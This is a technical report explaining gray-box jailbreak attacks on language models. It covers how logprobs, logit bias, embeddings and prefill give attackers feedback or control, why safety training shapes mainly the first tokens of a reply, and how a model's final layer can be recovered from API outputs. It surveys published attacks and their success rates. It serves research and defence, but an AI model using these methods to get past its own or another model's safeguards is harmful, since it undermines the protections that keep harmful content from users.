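# Gray-box jailbreak attacks on language models through logits and embeddings

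## Levels of access to a language model and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers who build chatbots on such models train them further to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request despite this training. Anyone with a chat window can attempt one, but sees only the model's replies. Some programming interfaces (APIs) also return numbers from inside the computation or let the user change them, and researchers have used this access to build jailbreaks. Many call these attacks gray-box, because they require more access than a chat window gives but less than having a copy of the model.

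### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a harmless question, such as "What colour is a clear sky at noon?" The chatbot wraps the question in a longer prompt before the model receives it, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, goes in front, and markers show whose turn it is. Software called a tokenizer cuts the whole prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025).

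Next, the model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of usually several thousand numbers that represents the token inside the model. The lookup table has one row per token, so typed text can only produce vectors in the table. The space around those vectors is continuous and almost entirely empty. An attacker who can give the model vectors directly can use points in that space that correspond to no token.

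The vectors then pass through the model's layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. A layer's output vector at a given position is called a hidden state. The hidden state that matters for the answer is at the last layer and the last position, just after the marker that opens the model's turn.

A single matrix turns that hidden state into scores. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives the step as a linear map, here with *z* for the scores:

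$$z = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b$$

Here *h* is the last hidden state, *W*<sub>out</sub> is the "output head", with one row per vocabulary token, and *z* is the list of logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the list into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. The logarithm of *p*<sub>i</sub> is the token's logprob. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with invented logits of 5, 4 and 2:

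| Token | Logit | Probability (*T* = 1) | Logprob | Probability (*T* = 0.5) | Probability (*T* = 1) after adding 3 to the logit of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 | 0.705 | −0.35 | 0.879 | 0.422 |
| The | 4 | 0.259 | −1.35 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| A | 2 | 0.035 | −3.35 | 0.002 | 0.422 |

The last column shows the effect of a logit bias, an API feature that lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. For the same question, the bias raises one token's chance of starting the answer from one in thirty to two in five.

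At *T* = 1, the gap between two tokens' logprobs equals the gap between their logits, so "Blue" leads "The" by 1 on both scales. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A full set of logprobs therefore carries the same information as the logits, apart from that constant, and papers use "logit access" and "logprob access" almost interchangeably. APIs usually return much less than the full set, giving only the top-k logprobs, which are those of the *k* most likely tokens.

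Finally, the system samples a token, drawing "Blue" about seven times in ten. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token. It appends the token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next token until it meets a stopping condition. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it, so the answer's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Someone with enough access can therefore compute the probability of an answer that the model never gave.

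### What each attacker can see and set

| Stage | Black-box attacker | Gray-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writes the user's part | Writes the user's part | Writes all of it, system prompt included |
| Embeddings | Nothing | Sets them, if the interface accepts vectors | Sees and sets them |
| Hidden states | Nothing | Sees or sets some, if the interface exposes them | Sees and sets them |
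| Logits and probabilities | Nothing | Sees top-k logprobs, or shifts scores by logit bias | Sees and sets them |
| Sampled tokens | Sees the text | Sees the text, and may write its beginning | Sees and sets them |
| Weights and gradients | Nothing | Nothing | Has the weights and computes gradients |

Few gray-box attackers have everything in the middle column. A typical published attack relies on one cell of it.

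The bottom row separates white-box access from the rest. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any input number would change the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to comply when added to a harmful request. It drew harmful answers from the open model Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests, and it became the white-box attack that later papers compare their own attacks with.

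It is unclear how much the gradients contribute. In a study of defences against prompt injection (instructions that a third party hides in a document or web page), Pandya and colleagues ran GCG's search with and without gradient guidance, and the two average loss curves were nearly the same. If this holds more widely, an attacker who can see output probabilities but not the weights is at less of a disadvantage than the access labels suggest.

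The middle column combines two different abilities, seeing a model's internal numbers and setting them. NIST, the US standards agency, separates these in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes query access as varying in how far the user controls generation, for example through logit bias, and in how rich the returned output is, for example whether it includes log probabilities (NIST, 2025).

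An attacker who can only read the numbers behind a model's output, such as logits, can use them as feedback. Even when the model returns the same refusal to every prompt, these numbers change and show which prompt came closer to working. The resulting attack is still an ordinary prompt. An attacker with write access changes the computation itself, by raising a token's score or feeding in a vector, and may not need an unusual prompt. A provider can make reading less useful by withholding the numbers or making them coarser, but this does not protect an interface that accepts a user's own vectors. Some attacks need both kinds of access. Wang et al. (2026), in *JULI*, read the top five logprobs and use them to manipulate the probabilities from which the answer is generated.

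Prefill, an API feature that lets the user write the start of the model's answer, is a borderline case that belongs with write access. Although the user supplies plain text, that text takes the place of the model's own output, which has the same effect as fixing the first sampled tokens by hand.

An access label describes what an attack uses on its target, which can be less than what the researchers had access to. Many gray-box results come from open-weight models, where the experimenters could have computed gradients but used only the output probabilities. Attackers can also develop a prompt on a surrogate model, a stand-in to which they have full access, and then send it to the real target. Zou and colleagues did this with open models, and the resulting prompts worked, at very different rates, on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The attack on those three was black-box, even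 though the prompts were developed with full access to other models.

### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, on text from the internet, a model continues a harmful request as readily as the question about the sky. Developers then train the model in two more ways, which NIST outlines. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both kinds of training have many purposes, including teaching the model to give refusals, which are replies that decline a request.

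A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. Safety training adjusts the weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal get higher logits than tokens that begin an answer. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measured the difference between the logits of the top refusal token and the top affirmative token at the first step. They found that safety training widened this gap on 97.5 to 99.8 percent of toxic prompts across three model families. This training does not guarantee that the model loses the underlying knowledge, and NIST warns that attackers can target it to recover capabilities it was meant to curb.

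That is what a jailbreak does. NIST defines it as an attack by the system's own user, through prompts, that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Attacks that shift scores or feed in vectors stretch this wording, since they do not work through the prompt alone, but researchers call them jailbreaks too. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, put the attacker's aim into a formula:

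$$\max_{P}\ \Pr\big(E(f(P),\,Q)=1\big)$$

*Q* is the harmful request, *P* is the prompt the attacker sends, *f*(*P*) is the model's response, and *E* is an evaluator that returns 1 if the response answers *Q* and is harmful. The probability is needed because sampling is random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on another.

Commercial chatbots often surround the model with separate filters, so an attacker must get past both the filters and the model. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes such a filter, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the filter and the response is still harmful. A prompt therefore fails if it is disguised so thoroughly that the model no longer gives a harmful answer.

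### Counting successes

The standard measure of a jailbreak's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. The judge can be a person, a program or another language model, and the choice of judge strongly affects the measured rate.

Early work used lists of phrases to judge whether an attack had succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows the GCG paper in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a set of stock phrases, mostly apologies and statements of inability. The list also includes "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so a reply that greeted the user before giving full instructions would have counted as a refusal. Researchers still use phrase lists because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation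 via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary metric on about 215,000 responses, and also reports results from a language-model judge. Phrase lists misclassify replies that apologise and then comply as safe, and misclassify nonsense and refusals in unlisted words as harmful.

Most recent papers use a trained classifier or a large language model to read the whole response and judge whether the attack succeeded. Reading past the opening matters especially for attacks on output probabilities, which often target only the first few tokens, because a model can agree at first and refuse in the next sentence. A judge that read only the opening would count that response as a success.

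The requests used to test jailbreaks usually come from one of two public collections. AdvBench is the set of harmful requests released with the GCG paper, and many papers use a smaller selection from it. *HarmBench* (2024) was created because its developers found earlier evaluations too narrow and too hard to compare. Its first run covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench sorts requests by subject (such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm) and by form (standard requests, requests with accompanying context, requests for copyrighted text, and requests that involve images). It also supplies a classifier to judge responses, which agrees with human raters about as well as GPT-4 does. Attack success rates from different papers are easier to compare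 when the papers all use HarmBench and its classifier.

Even then, an attack's success rate depends on the test conditions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak prompts against seven open models in their default state. They then resent the same prompts, changing only the system prompt to give the model a personality trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the temperature was set to 0 to remove sampling randomness. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2 percent to 58 percent, while a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 percent to 2 percent under one of the traits. In 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than the default did. Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests failed every time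 under every system prompt, so the personalities alone did not disable refusal. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the system prompt. Still, if two papers used different system prompts, a difference of ten or twenty points between their results may have nothing to do with the attacks.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. An attacker who sends twenty candidate prompts and keeps the best result will report a higher rate than one who sends a single prompt, even if the method is no better.

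A deeper limitation is that the attack success rate depends only on the text the model happened to produce. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models can refuse the same request and get the same score, even though one assigns far more probability to continuations that turn harmful. A gray-box attacker can sometimes see this difference directly, while a black-box attacker cannot.

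### One kind of access, three labels

Researchers broadly agree that an attack is white-box if it uses the model's weights and gradients, and black-box if it uses only text. Logprobs fall in between, and researchers have variously classified attacks that use them as white-box, gray-box, or black-box.

Two papers from 2026 call this access gray-box. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces an attack named RAILS, which assumes that the attacker can query the model and observe its logits but has no access to its weights or gradients. Park and colleagues use the term in the same way for an attack that reads token-level log probabilities.

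Other papers call access to log probabilities black-box. In the TASO paper, Wang and colleagues define black-box access as querying a model through an API and obtaining the log probabilities of the top tokens, up to 20 in OpenAI's case. *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Distribution Jailbreak attack, excludes parameters, gradients and hidden states from black-box access but allows the top 20 log probabilities. The JULI paper applies the term to an attacker who knows the top five log probabilities.

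Some papers classify access to logits as white-box. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, limits black-box attackers to textual output and gives white-box attackers "internal access to model states such as logits or gradients". The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses only two categories, black-box and white-box. It puts logit-based attacks in the white-box category, but acknowledges that these attackers may not have the other access that white-box implies.

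Different papers have given the same attack all three labels. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published a method that makes random changes to a prompt and keeps those that raise the logprob of a chosen first token. Park and colleagues call it gray-box. The TASO paper lists random search, evidently the same method, as black-box. Yi and colleagues discuss it among gradient-based white-box attacks, although it uses no gradients.

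Part of the confusion probably comes from older research on image classifiers. A classifier normally outputs a list of scores, so an attacker who sees the scores sees only what every customer sees. NIST follows that tradition in its chapter on predictive AI, where it counts attacks that use confidence scores or logits as one of two kinds of black-box attack. The other kind uses only the final label. A chatbot normally outputs text without the scores used to generate it. Under the older usage, an attack that needs those scores would still be called black-box, even though it would fail on most chat windows.

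NIST's taxonomy defines gray-box attacks, but the definition doesn't settle what the term covers. It describes them as a range that captures "adversarial knowledge between black-box and white-box attacks". Its examples are an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. The second example would count as white-box in almost any jailbreak paper. The chapter on generative AI repeats the idea of a middle ground and refers back to the earlier definition, and the glossary has no entry for the term. The definition is based on what the attacker knows, while logprobs and logit bias appear under a separate heading for what the attacker can do.

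The rest of this report defines the three terms by the access an interface gives the attacker. Black-box access means the attacker sends prompts and sees only the text that comes back. With gray-box access, the attacker also sees or sets some internal quantity, such as logprobs or embeddings, but has neither weights nor gradients. White-box access means the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. By these definitions, TASO's attacks on commercial models are gray-box, and so are JULI and Distribution Jailbreak where they read logprobs, regardless of the terms used in their papers. *DoubtProbe* uses "black-box" in the same sense, for an attacker who sees the final response but no intermediate quantity.

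A black-box attacker can still roughly estimate the probabilities that the API does not return by asking the same question many times and counting how often each first word appears. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such estimates to build an attack in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, and reserve the term black-box for interfaces that return only sampled text. They report that the estimates are sparse and noisy, and that repeating the sampling at every step of an answer takes very many queries. This report also classes their attack as black-box, because it derives all its numbers from counts of sampled text.

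## What output probabilities reveal that text does not

When a model refuses, the text shows which token the system drew at each step, but not how likely that token was or which other tokens were nearly as likely. Suppose a model starts its reply to one request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", with probability 0.98, and a rewording lowers that probability to 0.60. A user who sends each version once will probably read the same refusal twice, and at temperature 0 will read it every time. Yet the rewording raised the probability of a different first token from 0.02 to 0.40, and only the output probabilities show this.

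Some text-only attacks use a second language model to read the target's replies and revise the prompt. Fu and colleagues point out that these attacks stall when the target keeps returning the same stock refusal, because the repeated reply gives them no feedback.

### What it costs to measure a small difference

A harmless example shows how many queries it takes to estimate probabilities by counting repeated answers. Suppose the probability that a model's answer to "What colour is a clear sky at noon?" starts with "Blue" is 0.98, and 0.97 for a slightly different wording. The user asks each version *n* times and compares the shares of answers that start with "Blue".

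A share estimated from *n* samples has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true probability. The two sets of samples are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.97 \times 0.03}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0487}{n}}$$

A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors. The true difference is 0.01, so the user needs

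$$0.01 \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{0.0487}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{4 \times 0.0487}{0.01^2} = 1948$$

Detecting the difference from sampled text takes about 1,950 samples of each wording, or 3,900 in total. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, although it will point in the right direction about 98% of the time. If the API returns logprobs, one query for each wording is enough, because the user can compare the values listed for "Blue", −0.0202 and −0.0305, directly.

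The same formula gives very different costs for other pairs of probabilities:

| Probabilities to tell apart | Samples of each prompt, text only | Queries of each prompt, with logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.80 | about 22 | 1 |
| 0.98 and 0.97 | about 1,950 | 1 |
| 0.999 and 0.998 | about 12,000 | 1 |
| 0.9999 and 0.9998 | about 120,000 | 1 |

Counting works for large differences, but it becomes impractical when the model is nearly certain, as a well-trained model often is when it refuses. In the bottom row, the chance of a different opening has doubled, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A search that used the probabilities would keep the edit that caused this increase, but a text-only attacker would almost never notice it.

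The table overstates the gap between the two attackers in some ways. A text-only attacker can drop poor candidate prompts after a few samples instead of measuring every one this precisely. A single query is enough only if the token of interest is among the top *k* and the API returns the same numbers each time. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that identical calls to OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. An attacker may therefore need a few repeats to confirm a very small difference.

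### How much lies behind a one-word answer

Probabilities can reveal far more than how close a model came to another answer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured this with a task unrelated to safety. The researchers showed three open vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text) computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They asked whether a certain object was in each scene and told the model to answer in one word. That "yes" or "no" carries one bit of information. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers to guess other facts about the scene from the logits behind the word.

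A classifier given only Qwen3-VL-8B's two highest logits, in practice those of "yes" and "no", correctly identified whether the object was small or large 56 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With several hundred logits it was right 87 percent of the time, close to the 89 percent for a classifier given the model's hidden states. The logits also revealed properties that the question didn't mention, such as the size of a sphere when the question was only about "a blue sphere", though less accurately than the mentioned ones.

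Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the test with only the top 20 logits visible, the number that many commercial APIs return. Accuracy on size fell to between 63 and 67 percent. Estimates of the number of other objects in the scene were off by an average of about 1.55 or slightly more, compared with 2.0 for blind guesses and 0.6 for estimates from hidden states. A short list of logprobs therefore leaks some information, but much less than the full set. The classifiers beat chance with as few as 100 training queries and stopped improving at around 5,000.

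The result shows that the scores of tokens the model never used can carry information that its answer leaves out. It doesn't show that anyone can predict a jailbreak from logits, since these classifiers classify images rather than intentions.

### Refusals look alike from the first token

To use probabilities as feedback, an attacker needs to know what a refusal looks like in them. Fu and colleagues found that refusals have a recognisable pattern in the very first token. They gave three open models a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones, and recorded the probability distribution over the first token of each reply. They then calculated how similar the distributions within each set were:

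$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{JSD}/\log N}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, M)$$

*P*<sub>i</sub> is the first-token distribution for prompt *i*, *M* is the average of all *N* distributions, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of the *P*<sub>i</sub> from *M*. It is zero if every prompt gives the same distribution, and log *N* if no two prompts share a possible first token. The similarity score *S* therefore runs from 0.5 to 1, so a score of 0.566 is close to the minimum. To make the contrast clearer, the last two columns below give the divergence behind each score as a share of its maximum.

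| Model | Similarity, refusals | Similarity, ordinary answers | Share of maximum divergence, refusals | Share of maximum divergence, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.975 | 0.566 | 3% | 77% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.914 | 0.538 | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.741 | 0.521 | 35% | 92% |

Llama-3-8B has almost the same first-token distribution for any harmful request, with most of the probability on words such as "I" and "Sorry". Ordinary answers start in many different ways. An attacker can therefore average the distributions from many refused requests and treat distance from that average as a sign that a prompt is weakening the refusal.

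The pattern is much weaker in Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three. This may be partly because the team grouped distributions by whether the request was harmful or ordinary. If Qwen3-8B answered some of the harmful requests, those answers were counted as refusals and made refusals look more varied. Newer models may also refuse in more varied ways, but three models are too few to tell.

Distance from the refusal pattern is an imperfect guide, because a model can move away from its usual refusal and still give an irrelevant answer. Fu and colleagues still built an attack, Distribution Jailbreak, on this signal. It succeeded on at least 90 percent of requests to each of the three open models and at least 94 percent to GPT-4.1, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. How much the probabilities contributed is unclear, because the attack started from jailbreak prompts already in circulation. A version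 that used the signal without those prompts succeeded on no more than 15 percent of requests to any of the four models in that comparison.

If an API returns no logprobs, the attack estimates the distribution by repeatedly sampling the first token. Fu and colleagues list the cost of this sampling as the method's main limitation, as expected from the arithmetic above. When an API does return logprobs, an attack may need only a few of them. JULI, for example, works with only the top five.

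### Why safety training leaves its mark on the first few tokens

Fu and colleagues attribute the uniform refusals to safety training, which rewards a narrow set of refusal phrases whatever the request. They did not test this by comparing the models with versions from before safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already made that comparison in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes how a model starts its answer and has little effect on what follows, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

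The arithmetic of probabilities allows such a shortcut. Write *x* for a harmful request and *h* for a harmful answer with tokens *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\Pr(h \mid x) = \Pr(h_1 \mid x) \times \Pr(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. The model will then almost never give the answer on its own, even if it would almost certainly continue the answer once past the first token.

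Qi and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma model started with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. The team then tested the base models, which had no safety training, by starting their replies with a refusal phrase. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions without such a phrase, but to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent with one. The model had evidently learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching the model the opening words.

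They also fed the base and safety-trained versions the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, when the safety-trained model's predictions were close to the base model's.

If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it 42.1 percent of the time before this training and 2.8 percent afterwards. The success rate of GCG, the gradient-based attack, fell by about half on the same instructions, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. Shallow training seems to explain nearly all of the weakness to a prewritten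 opening, but only part of the weakness to optimised prompts.

The way developers train models helps explain why the effects of safety training stop at the opening of a reply. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably starts with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

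Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation. When a model trains on an example reply, the pressure to raise the logit of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives this token. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, the pressure is 0.95. Once "I cannot fulfil your" is in place, the model may give "request" a probability of 0.99, which reduces the pressure to 0.01, so training changes the model's prediction of the first word much more than its prediction of the fifth.

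Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after the first few. Measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B support a weaker version, in which probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around one half, since the rest of a refusal can be phrased in many ways. At that level, training still puts a fair amount of pressure on the later tokens, so the argument explains why training concentrates on the opening but not why it would leave the later tokens unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for this concentration. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive training signals from many positions at once.

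Other recent work supports the idea that a small number of tokens account for much of the effect of safety training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models on harmful questions, and labels the 50 tokens that differ most "safety tokens". The logit gap that Li and Liu measured at the first step is consistent with this idea.

Two findings complicate the view that safety training is shallow. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can turn to harmful content even after a long stretch of refusal, so a refusal can fail even when its opening is secure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still recognise harmful content deep into an answer. When the experimenters interrupted an answer with the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the hidden states at that marker separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation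 was clearer the longer the answer had run. Safety training is therefore shallow in its effect on the model's output, since the information needed to refuse is still present inside the model but has little influence on the next token.

Shallow training is not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as the norm in current models, but reports on a model trained to write an assessment of the request before a token that marks its decision. The difference between the trained and untrained versions was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. In such a model, the first token would presumably reveal much less about whether the model will refuse.

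Most detailed measurements come from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. The comparison requires output probabilities from both the base model and its safety-trained version, and developers of leading commercial models rarely offer access to both. It remains uncertain how shallow safety training is in the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### What logprobs reveal about the model itself

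Output probabilities reveal information about a particular reply and, when collected over many prompts, part of the model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used probabilities collected this way to recover the final layer of commercial models, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits.

This is possible because the matrix that turns the hidden state into logits has low rank. A model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so its 100,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

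Suppose a toy model has the vocabulary "Blue", "The" and "A", its hidden state is a single number *h*, and its final layer multiplies *h* by 5, 4 and 2 to get the three logits. When *h* is 1 the logits are 5, 4 and 2, and when *h* is 2 they are 10, 8 and 4. Every prompt gives logits in the same proportions, so all possible outputs lie on one line in three-dimensional space. Anyone who sees the logits for a few prompts can work out that the hidden state has only one number and that the weights are in the ratio 5:4:2. They can't tell whether the weights are 5, 4 and 2 or half those values, because halving the weights and doubling the hidden state gives the same logits.

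Real models work the same way with more dimensions. Let *W* be the final layer, and let *H* be a matrix whose columns are the hidden states for many different prompts. The logits for all these prompts form the matrix

$$Q = WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

where *G* can be any invertible square matrix. The number of independent columns in *Q* grows with each new prompt until it reaches the size of the hidden state, and then stops. That count gives the hidden size. Standard linear algebra then splits *Q* into two factors, which gives *WG* for some unknown *G*. This is what recovering the layer "up to symmetries" means. The attacker has the right matrix in an unknown system of coordinates, and Carlini and colleagues proved that for a standard transformer the outputs alone can't determine *W* exactly.

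"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers reconstructed all the logits from top-five logprobs and logit bias, since they knew of no commercial API that returned the full set. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract either. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

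Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full output distributions and found that the number of independent directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. Errors in the data can only raise this count, and developers usually choose powers of two, so they estimated that the true number was 4,096. They also showed that once someone has mapped the space of possible outputs, the probabilities of about 4,096 tokens are enough to calculate those of the rest of the vocabulary. For a model of this size, they estimated that this reduces the API calls needed to get one full distribution from about 25,000 to 800.

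The recovered layer is of limited use to a jailbreaker. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 410 million weights, while models of that width typically have around seven billion. GCG's gradients depend on every layer between the prompt and the output, so an attacker who has only the last layer can't calculate them. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer, and no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because the steps between layers are non-linear.

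An attacker can use the layer to convert a full set of logits back into the last hidden state, in the same unknown coordinates. The conversion adds no information about the reply beyond what the logits contain, but it helps explain why Fedzechkina's classifiers did nearly as well with a few hundred logits as with the hidden states.

The clearest use of a recovered layer so far is a privacy attack that tests whether a given passage was in a model's training data. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this using gradients calculated for the last layer alone. On open models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the method scored at most 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to wrongly flag only 1 percent of new passages, it caught about 1.5 to 4 percent of the training passages. It beat earlier methods with similar access but did worse than the paper's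 own attacks with full access to the weights.

The same leak can also help customers detect model updates that a provider did not announce. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space of a model's possible outputs works as a signature, which differed even between successive saved versions of one small model during training. If a model's outputs change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden system prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes as well, the final layer has changed. This use is one reason Finlayson and colleagues recommended that providers consider keeping logprobs available. An attacker could run the same check to learn that a target had changed, but not whether the new version was easier to jailbreak.

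## Published attacks that use output probabilities

Researchers have used output probabilities for jailbreaks in two ways. In some attacks, the attacker uses the probabilities to score many versions of a prompt and keeps the one most likely to produce an agreeable reply. The model then writes its answer as usual. In other attacks, the attacker inserts tokens that the model ranked but did not choose into the answer while the model is still writing it.

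The commercial models in these experiments came out between 2022 and 2025, so the success rates may not hold for the models on sale in late 2026.

### Scoring prompts by the reply they make likely

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started from a handwritten prompt and improved it by random search, scoring each version by the logprob of an agreeable first word in the model's reply. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the answer 10 out of 10.

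| Target | Released | Handwritten prompt alone | With search on logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | July 2023 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 28% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | February 2024 | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | April 2024 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72% | 100% |

The results on Llama-3-8B show most clearly how much logprobs can help. The handwritten prompt alone never worked on this model, but adding a search guided by logprobs raised the attack success rate to 100 percent.

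In the other rows, the last column reflects several causes. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt and search together reached 50 percent, and the rate rose to 100 percent only when the searches built on earlier successes. On GPT-4o, the team's standard prompt failed every time and search barely helped, so they wrote a new prompt for that model, which accounts for the 72 percent. The choice of handwritten prompt mattered even more on R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG. The standard prompt with search reached 12 percent there, while a different handwritten prompt reached 90 percent without search. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard prompt succeeded every time, so using logprobs could not raise the rate.

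Anyone can still download the three open models in the table and read all their logits. OpenAI began returning up to 20 logprobs per token for its chat models in December 2023. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes OpenAI's API as exposing them.

Anthropic returned no logprobs for its Claude models, so the search could not run on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried prompts they had developed on GPT-4, which worked every time on Claude 3 Sonnet but never on Claude 3 Opus, though both models were released in March 2024. They then used prefill, which Anthropic allowed, and reached a 100 percent success rate on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, although the judge wrongly counted several Claude 2.1 responses as jailbreaks. Withholding logprobs blocked the search but did little for the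 models' overall safety while prefill was available.

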